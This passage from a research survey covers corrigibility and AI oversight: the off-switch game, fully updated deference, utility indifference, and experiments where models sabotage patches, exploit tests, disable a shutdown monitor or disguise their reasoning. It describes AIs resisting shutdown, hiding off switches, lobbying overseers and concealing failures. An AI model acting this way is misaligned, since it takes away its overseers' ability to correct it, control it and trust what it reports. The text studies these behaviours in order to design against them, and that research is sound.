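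They also tested the mechanism on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher who was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An unmodified copy of Mixtral served as the reference policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

The agents used most of their budget early, to switch to a simple pattern of saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the unmodified model better than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one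 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, since silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal predictor.

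Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. Suppose one model predicts that the drivers take the short route 30% of the time, and another predicts that they never take it. The pessimistic imitator then takes the short route with probability 0 and the long one with probability 0.7, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true description of the drivers is among the plausible models, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the drivers. The method isn't computable in practice, so they could not test it.

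Errors in the reward can also defeat a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have lighter tails, so the result is more a warning about future reward sources than a finding about current ones.

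### Adjusting conservatism from observed failures

All these penalties need a weight, and sometimes no weight works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched for a working weight in four small grid worlds, with a penalty based on the KL divergence between the distributions of states that the policies visit. To work, a weight had to rank a truly better policy above both the frozen safe policy and a policy that exploited a faulty reward. In two of the worlds, none of the ten training runs had such a weight. In the other two, the share of runs with one ranged from none to all, depending on the world and on how the agent chose actions from its value estimates.

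Another approach sets the limit from data about failures. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap how much more often a new policy may take any action than a safe policy does. With a cap of 5, if the safe policy takes an action on 1% of trips, the new policy can take it on at most 5%. The user states a tolerable failure rate, and the method finds the cap from records of the safe policy's failures. This assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same results. If the supervisor stops checking the aisle because the robots have been careful, the old records understate the risk.

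Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the AI is working. At each step the AI proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. Overseers, which may be weaker models, also score each action. One of the proposals is a baseline action $a_0$, assumed to be harmless. The penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ has the same form as the attainable utility penalty, with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values.

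The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$ and then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight for the next step is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure rate the user will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a failure raises the weight by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 successes to cancel one failure, which holds the long-run rate at one in twenty.

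Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. If $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the excess over the target is at most 0.11 after 100 decisions and 0.011 after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. But it requires a baseline action that never causes a loss, and deferring or doing nothing wouldn't qualify on a motorway.

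The main test used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always clean and served as the baseline action. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten calls, and each call included only four random files from the project.

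The last column of the table is calculated from these results. It gives the success rate a designer could expect from choosing at random between the least and most thorough patches, in proportions that produce the same rate of flawed patches.

| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
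| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, as the theorem guarantees. The overseers contributed much less, since replacing them with a weighted coin would have solved nearly as many problems. The method's advantage is that it finds the right proportions without anyone knowing the sabotage rate in advance. When that rate jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a 5% target, the method let through 6.1% flawed patches, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. The choice of baseline action also mattered little, as four ways of choosing it gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1% with a target of 10%.

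In the second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which some choices are unethical. Players can't choose to do nothing in these games, so the baseline action was the choice with the fewest violations at that point. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

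A third test compared the method with a fixed attainable utility penalty in a grid where the risk of harming animals rose and fell with the seasons. When both had violation rates of about 22.5%, the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight earned 62.

The baseline in this method is one action in the current state, so it contains no human responses. The method doesn't predict how people would respond to that or any other action. An overseer could account for people's reactions in its score, but the overseers in the software test judged only whether a patch looked suspicious. Human correction enters the method through the loss, after people have found a failure.

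The guarantee therefore depends on detecting failures. Random errors in the feedback average out, but concealed failures don't. If the AI hides half of its failures and the target is 5%, the observed rate can stay at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati also caution that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average. The weight rises only after a failure, which is too late if the first one can't be undone.

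## Acting now on corrections expected later

An AI that can predict people's objections could become more cautious before a failure occurs. If the warehouse robot expects the supervisor to object at eleven to its driving between the lamps, it could take the long route at ten. But the same skill would let it act on approval she never gave, or stop listening to her because it believes it knows what she will say.

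### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot that has a plan and that a human can switch off. The robot can bypass her and carry out the plan at once, tell her about the plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to her. She does know, though she couldn't have programmed all her preferences into the robot beforehand.

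Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the plan when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average.

With $U$ for the value of the plan, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

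$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

The robot would lose 6 by switching itself off (the first term) and 8 by acting at once (the second). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human chooses rationally. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

The result depends on the veto carrying information about the plan's value. Suppose the human allowed 60% of plans at random. Waiting would then be worth $0.6 \times (-2) = -1.2$, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the plan looked good on average, the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robots with fixed rewards likewise treated the supervisor's visit as an event to plan around. A robot that is unsure of its goal can also predict that she may stop it, but it has a reason to let her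 if her veto carries that information.

This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. In the last column of the table, the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
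| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that knows the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human to decide and loses 0.5 by waiting for the fallible one. With these payoffs, it should act without waiting for her once it is more than about 97.4% sure the plan is worth 10. If she erred 20% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 88.9%.

In the paper's own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

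It is sometimes sensible for an AI to bypass human correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also shouldn't make every robot extremely unsure. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

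In this idealised game, a robot that is certain the human would veto its plan can drop it without asking, and one that is certain of approval can go ahead. Neither robot loses anything by not asking if the human is rational and the predictions are right. Any reason to treat predicted objections differently from predicted approvals must therefore come from mistakes or from something the game leaves out.

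### Fully updated deference

A capable AI might reach the bottom rows of that table without asking anyone. This is the basis of Yudkowsky's objection that an AI deferring only because it is unsure will stop once it has learned all it can. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI can rule out blue. If it then guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it can expect to achieve half of what is possible.

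If the AI accepts shutdown, people will pursue their own goals. The AI should prefer this if they would achieve its goal more than half as well as it could. With $n$ equally likely theories left, the threshold falls to $1/n$, so wide uncertainty seems to make an AI easy to switch off.

But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is true, and then act on it. This achieves nearly everything possible, however many theories it started with. Yudkowsky points out that the AI will protect itself even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee a time when further evidence will no longer be worth collecting and will act now to reach it.

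Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, they wrote, it might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. In the earlier example, waiting for the fallible human was worth 5.3. If the robot could learn the plan's true value by reading her messages all morning, and doing so lost 0.2 in value, disabling the switch would be worth $6 - 0.2 = 5.8$.

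If the robot interprets the human's messages correctly, the human benefits from being ignored. The danger is that an AI's way of learning will lead it to the wrong goal. In the essay's example, the AI's makers built it to interpret evidence in a way that always leads it to want paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people which colour they like, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. It has taken account of every correction it could understand, but it couldn't understand the one people needed to make, which was that they didn't want paperclips.

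Stuart Russell co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which works on AIs of this kind. He replied in the same essay that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. An AI that starts with broad uncertainty would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if the designers left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% worse, people would still get 99.9% of the benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

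He also argued that "keep observing" is itself a plan that people might veto. An AI that blocks a railway line or uses scarce resources while it studies people can't be sure they would allow it, so it has a reason to ask them about that too. The only exception would be a way of observing that was guaranteed to be harmless, and he questioned whether that would be a problem.

Yudkowsky answered that for any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI's final best guess would be far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needed no correction, but it wouldn't make the AI accept correction, so if the programmers had left out a line of the rule, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

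Russell's point about observing applies to an AI that is still unsure whether people would mind, but not to one that has wrongly concluded that their objection is unimportant. The essay traces the rest of the dispute to whether an AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if such an error is possible, and otherwise Russell's does. A designer who doesn't know whether it is possible can still use uncertainty about goals while the AI has a lot to learn, but shouldn't rely on it as the only reason the AI accepts correction.

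### Errors that the human's orders don't fix

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a small programming error can produce such a model. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal setting in which an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. In the example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do.

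In 90% of games, the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The robot is faulty and the action is harmful in 5% of games, which lowers the average by $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

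Giving the human an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey. A shutdown order is evidence about the risky action, but in the faulty robot's view no evidence could make shutting down the better choice. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can tell the robot to take the safe action and switch it off if it doesn't. The average is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Even this fails if the robot can take a route that gives the human no chance to press the switch.

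A robot can predict human orders well and still be unsafe when it stops following them. One proposed safeguard makes a robot follow orders for a trial period, and then keep following them permanently if its model has predicted them badly. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Each time the human orders the good action, the order matches the robot's prediction, so its accuracy looks perfect. After the trial, it always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore every later shutdown order.

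Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. These games show that a faulty robot can be impossible to correct, but the 10% error rate is an assumption, and they don't show how common such faults would be.

### When the AI has private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has written code that works on only one of them. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely. Only she knows which version the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version its code works on.

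| Her system | Running code for 1.0 | Running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average, while a human with version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth 2 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

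They do better if the AI runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, so she refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. Both players want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational, yet under the best policy the AI acts without asking her half the time.

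Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI ask less often. Limited communication between them can have the same effect. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss. In the file example, the AI would tell her which code it had written, and the average would be $(3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2$, which is better than either policy without communication.

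When the robot expects that the supervisor would change an order if she knew what it knows, it should usually tell her instead of acting on the order it thinks she would give. The main objection is that this takes time. As Garber and colleagues point out, the results on deference require that human feedback take no time or effort, and a supervisor who gets hundreds of questions an hour will start to answer them carelessly. In the off-switch game, careless answers give the robot a reason to stop asking.

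### Feedback given in hindsight

Developers can also train an AI on judgments people make later. Language models often learn from ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. When an answer's value depends on what the user does next, this rating is partly a prediction, and the model can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), moved the rating later. A simulated user talks to the model and makes a decision, a second model simulates the consequences, and then an evaluator rates the conversation. The second model's predictions may be wrong, but the first model can't improve its rating by distorting them, because they don't depend on what it told the user.

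The researchers trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the user needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three products on offer only from the adviser. A larger Llama model played the user, the evaluator and the simulator of outcomes, and provided 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The user's benefit was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

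As a model was trained on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, this model told a user that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people, who rated the adviser from 1 to 5, once after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

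| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were at first almost equally satisfied with the two advisers, although one left people much worse off. This is good evidence that training on predicted later judgments can work better than training on present ones. The case is an easy one, however, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and people soon find out which. Liang and colleagues caution that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. A model might also learn to recommend products whose faults never appear in the simulation.

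The method differs in one important way from an AI that anticipates a correction and acts on it. The trained adviser doesn't predict that a customer will regret a purchase and then block it. It tells the truth about the television, and the customer still decides. (Training on approval that an overseer gives in advance reverses the order of judgment and outcome.)

### What published rules ask of current models

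On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Models therefore can't avoid making some predictions, and the Spec limits what they may do with them.

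According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should consider more than "what the user appears to want immediately", including how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. For example, GPT can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they may regret it later. But if GPT only expects the user to choose something later, it must not act as though the user had already chosen it. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

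According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of the Model Spec on human oversight says GPT should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should report any disagreement with its overseers' decisions and may not get around a prohibition by delegating the work. The rule on delegation would cover a robot that builds a second robot to do what the first is not allowed to do.

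OpenAI also began letting users override the principle that GPT should control and communicate its side effects. These rules all describe intended behaviour, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

An earlier OpenAI explanation addresses the most ambitious kind of predicted approval, an AI's belief that humanity would eventually thank it. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but says this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It says models should instead follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result.

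Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on rules of action. But Anthropic takes a similar position on oversight. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize safety when Claude's aims conflict, which for now means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason, which is close to Carey's, is that a current model may have mistaken views or flawed values.

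Microsoft's draft code of conduct is stricter about when a model may finish a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that a model must accept shutdown and must let a task fail if completing it would require working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

The Model Spec's distinction between a prediction and a decision can apply to the warehouse robot. These cases are illustrations and do not come from the Spec.

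| What the supervisor has decided | What the robot predicts | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| It should drive between the lamps | She will regret this | Warn her, and drive if she confirms |
| It must not wedge the fire door open | She would lift the ban if asked | Ask, and leave the door alone until she answers |
| It should shut down now | She will wish she had waited | Tell her why, and shut down |
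| Nothing about cutting a padlock to reach the boxes | She would agree | Ask, and leave the padlock alone until she answers |
| Nothing about cutting a padlock to reach the boxes | She would object | Leave the padlock alone |

In the first three cases, the supervisor's latest real decision stands, whether the robot expects her to become stricter or more lenient. Her predicted change of mind is only a reason to talk to her. In the last two cases, where she hasn't decided anything, a predicted objection is enough to stop the robot, but a predicted approval isn't enough to let it go ahead.

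Even there, the asymmetry depends on the stakes. The robot has to move one box to reach another, and nobody wants it to ask each time. It has to take such small steps on approval it only expects, which is part of the judgment OpenAI wants from its models. A designer could also write a stronger rule against doing anything the overseers would prohibit if asked. That rule would restrain the robot whatever the stakes, even if nobody had objected.

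### Predicted objections and predicted approvals

The argument for treating predicted approvals and predicted objections differently is that wrongly predicting approval does more harm. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, a wrongly predicted approval loses 20, while a wrongly predicted objection gives up a gain of 10. In the second case, the supervisor may notice at eleven that the boxes are still there and tell the robot to go ahead, so the loss may be only an hour's delay.

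The difference is larger when an AI searches for plans. Suppose there are 100 harmful shortcuts, and for each one the robot has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that the supervisor would approve. If the errors are independent, the chance that the robot makes this mistake about at least one shortcut is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A robot looking for the fastest route will tend to find that shortcut. If the robot instead wrongly expects an objection to one of 100 harmless routes, it still has 99 others.

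The errors may also depend on the AI's interests. The language models that judged their own replacement more harshly than someone else's give reason to suspect this. An AI that could act on predicted approval would benefit from overestimating how much its supervisor would approve.

The strongest objection is that refraining can itself cause harm, as with the person in the water vat or the car at speed. If the robot finds a packer trapped under a fallen shelf and can't reach the supervisor, it should cut the padlock on the tool cabinet without waiting for her answer.

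Predicted objections can also restrain an AI too much. If it refused every request that somebody might later regret, it would make many decisions for people, such as whether to send an angry email. OpenAI avoids this by having GPT raise the possibility of regret and leave the choice to the user.

An AI could even treat a predicted objection as permission to act. Suppose the robot predicts that the supervisor will be angry if the aisle is still blocked at noon, so it jams its off-switch to make sure it can finish. It is trying to prevent something she would object to, but it overrides her to do so. A predicted objection should therefore only rule out actions the robot was considering, and never justify a new one.

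With these limits, the asymmetry is a sensible default wherever waiting keeps the options open. The supervisor can handle many emergencies by giving permission beforehand, for example by telling the robot it may break anything in the building to free a trapped person. The robot then acts on a decision she has actually made. She won't think of every emergency, so the rule will sometimes prevent a rescue she would have welcomed.

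An impact penalty can also lead a robot to act on predicted approval, even when no rule allows it. In the earlier example of replacements, the baseline included the shelves that the supervisor would probably have built if the robot had stood idle, so the robot got a lower penalty for building them than for clearing the aisle as she had asked. The penalty favored carrying out a decision that she would have made only in circumstances that never arose.

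A designer might try to build the asymmetry into the penalty by letting the prediction raise it but never lower it. The robot would compute the penalty for each task with and without the predicted shelves and use the larger figure. For building the shelves, the penalty is 4.5 with the prediction and 90 without it, so the robot would use 90. For clearing the aisle, it is 145.5 with the prediction and 60 without it, so the robot would use 145.5. Building the shelves, which nobody asked for, would still have the lower penalty. Clearing the aisle, the task she set, has the lower penalty only if the prediction is left out of the baseline.

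## Objectives that give no reason to influence corrections

In the shelf-building example, a forecast of what the supervisor would choose changed the robot's score, which gave the robot a reason to act on the forecast. Some designs address this incentive more directly by using an objective under which the robot gains nothing by making a correction more or less likely. The supervisor is still free to correct the robot.

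### Compensating an AI for being switched off

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that has a reason to keep its switch working but no reason to cause or prevent its use.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses the idea in a small model. The AI acts once, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The utility function $U_N$ describes the normal task, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down.

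The obvious way to combine them is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, but it is hard to choose how much a shutdown should be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse robot's task is worth 10 and the supervisor will press the button with probability 0.4. The robot can lower this probability to 0.05 by hiding the button or raise it to 0.95 by misbehaving, and either action subtracts 1 from its utility.

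| What the robot does | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Hides the button | 8.55 | 9.55 | 9 |
| Provokes the supervisor | 0.45 | 19.45 | 9 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the robot hides the button. If it is worth too much, the robot provokes the supervisor. The last column adds a compensating term $f$ to $U_S$ whenever she presses the button after a first action $a_1$:

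$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1]$$

The first part adds the score the robot could have expected from the task, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same in both cases, so the options differ only by the penalty of 1. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI won't give up any amount of score, however small, to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when the press comes, because $f$ doesn't depend on its second action.

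A fixed payment of 10 would also have made the AI indifferent to correction here, but only while the task was worth 10. If the AI later won a lottery and so had more to lose from being corrected, it would again have a reason to prevent the correction.

The same method can stop the reward for a later job from influencing how a robot does an earlier one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. If the designer simply adds the two rewards, the robot gives everybody a wristband, because that earns 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly by appearance. Adding a compensating term when the robot switches jobs cancels whatever it stood to gain from serving drinks. The robot then judges honestly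 at the door and still serves people with wristbands afterwards.

### What compensation leaves broken

Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that shuts down on request, doesn't prevent or cause the request, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise does its task. Utility indifference doesn't meet the requirement about successors. Suppose the warehouse robot builds a second robot, and the time spent fitting it with a receiver for the shutdown signal lowers the first robot's utility by 0.01. Without the receiver, the second robot will keep running after a shutdown, which lowers $U_S$ by 100. But the compensation rises by 100 to offset this, so the first robot leaves the receiver out to avoid losing the 0.01.

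LessWrong's *utility indifference* treats the subtraction itself as a warning sign, on the principle "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an AI could delete the compensating term without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, to give the AI a small reason to keep the term.

A second fault comes from conditioning on "not pressed" in the formula. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI on heads and 0 on tails, for an expected value of 5. The AI could build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ would be 10. The compensation would give the AI the same 10 on tails, so the AI would build the arm to raise its expected value from 5 to 10.

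An AI that couldn't reach its shutdown button might commit to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. If it knew that people would shut it down after what it regarded as very good news, it would also have a reason to change those people.

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve this second problem. The formula uses the toss's value in the cases where nobody presses the button. A counterfactual version would use the value the toss would have if a press had no effect, which is 5 with or without the arm.

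### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to fix the problem with successors. The paper's running example is a simulated car factory. In each time step, an agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on a petrol car is worth −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

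Delaying the button press by one step gains the agent $20 - 10 = 10$, while lobbying means making one fewer car, worth 2. Without a safety layer, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. When each round of lobbying could delay the press by at least 1.5 steps, people hadn't pressed the button by the time the factory closed after 25 steps.

The agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were made worth 2 after the button press, but at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. A designer would have to know the exact figure before starting the agent, because the agent would lobby anyone who chose it later. Holtman builds on Armstrong's answer by having the agent calculate the balancing amount when people press the button.

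Holtman proves that the resulting agents meet all five conditions from 2015, and a sixth, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. The agents also have a reason to protect key parts of the safety layer. The proofs are about ideal agents, and the simulated agent predicts its world perfectly. Holtman later found a case in which an agent satisfied every condition and was still less corrigible than people would want.

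### Scoring an action as if the AI had refused correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, replaces the compensation with a counterfactual about the AI's own choice. The designer first lets the AI refuse corrections at no cost, so each action $a$ comes in a refusing version $a_0$ and an accepting version $a_1$. The AI then predicts $Q_G(s, a_0)$, the total it could expect under its original goal $G$ if it took the action and refused. That prediction becomes the reward for both versions, with a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

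$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1]$$

The AI receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and nothing that happens later adds to it. With the earlier numbers and $\delta = 1$, the warehouse robot has these options.

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally and refuses shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Works normally and accepts shutdown | 6 | 11 |
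| Hides the button and refuses shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Hides the button and accepts shutdown | 8.55 | 10 |

A robot that could refuse a correction without effort would waste effort by hiding the button, so hiding it lowers the predicted score. The bonus then makes accepting the correction better than refusing it. The robot also no longer has a reason to use the arm in the coin example, because a robot that ignores the button gets 5 on average whether or not the arm presses it.

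The main theorem covers any original goal that doesn't place a value on which goal the AI has. For these goals, the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the AI's best actions would be the same if its goal were certain to survive every authorised correction. Up to the first request for a correction, the AI also does as well by the original goal as it did before the transformation, provided the world responds to what the AI does and not to what its goal is. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would do better by the original one if corrections had no effect.

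In one experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time and had its own button that disabled it, but only one tile was an authorised channel. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum. No other agent did so in more than 10% of runs. An agent that couldn't refuse shutdown disabled the authorised tile in 62.5% of runs, so forced obedience alone doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with shutdown.

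Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

| Average over three models | Goal of passing the tests | Same goal, told how to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
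| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models stopped resisting the monitor but cheated as much as before, as the theory predicts, since the transformation doesn't change the original goal. The evidence for the transformation itself is weaker, because the researchers described the new goal in a prompt instead of training the models on it, and they gave no group a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone. In the earlier shutdown tests, clear instructions removed most of the resistance.

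Hudson claims that the transformation works for almost any goal, whereas the off-switch game needs an AI that already shares the human's goals. Hudson also says that the transformation works when the AI models itself and its shutdown signal as part of the world, and that a later version of Holtman's design can't handle this case. An extension penalises actions that create uncorrectable successors, but somebody has to list those actions first.

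The design gives the AI a working way to refuse, which is dangerous if training goes wrong. It also makes the AI choose its work as though nobody would ever interrupt it. For example, a warehouse robot that expects to be switched off at eleven has no reason to make sure its forks are empty by then, unless its original goal gives it one.

### Planning as if the objective will never change

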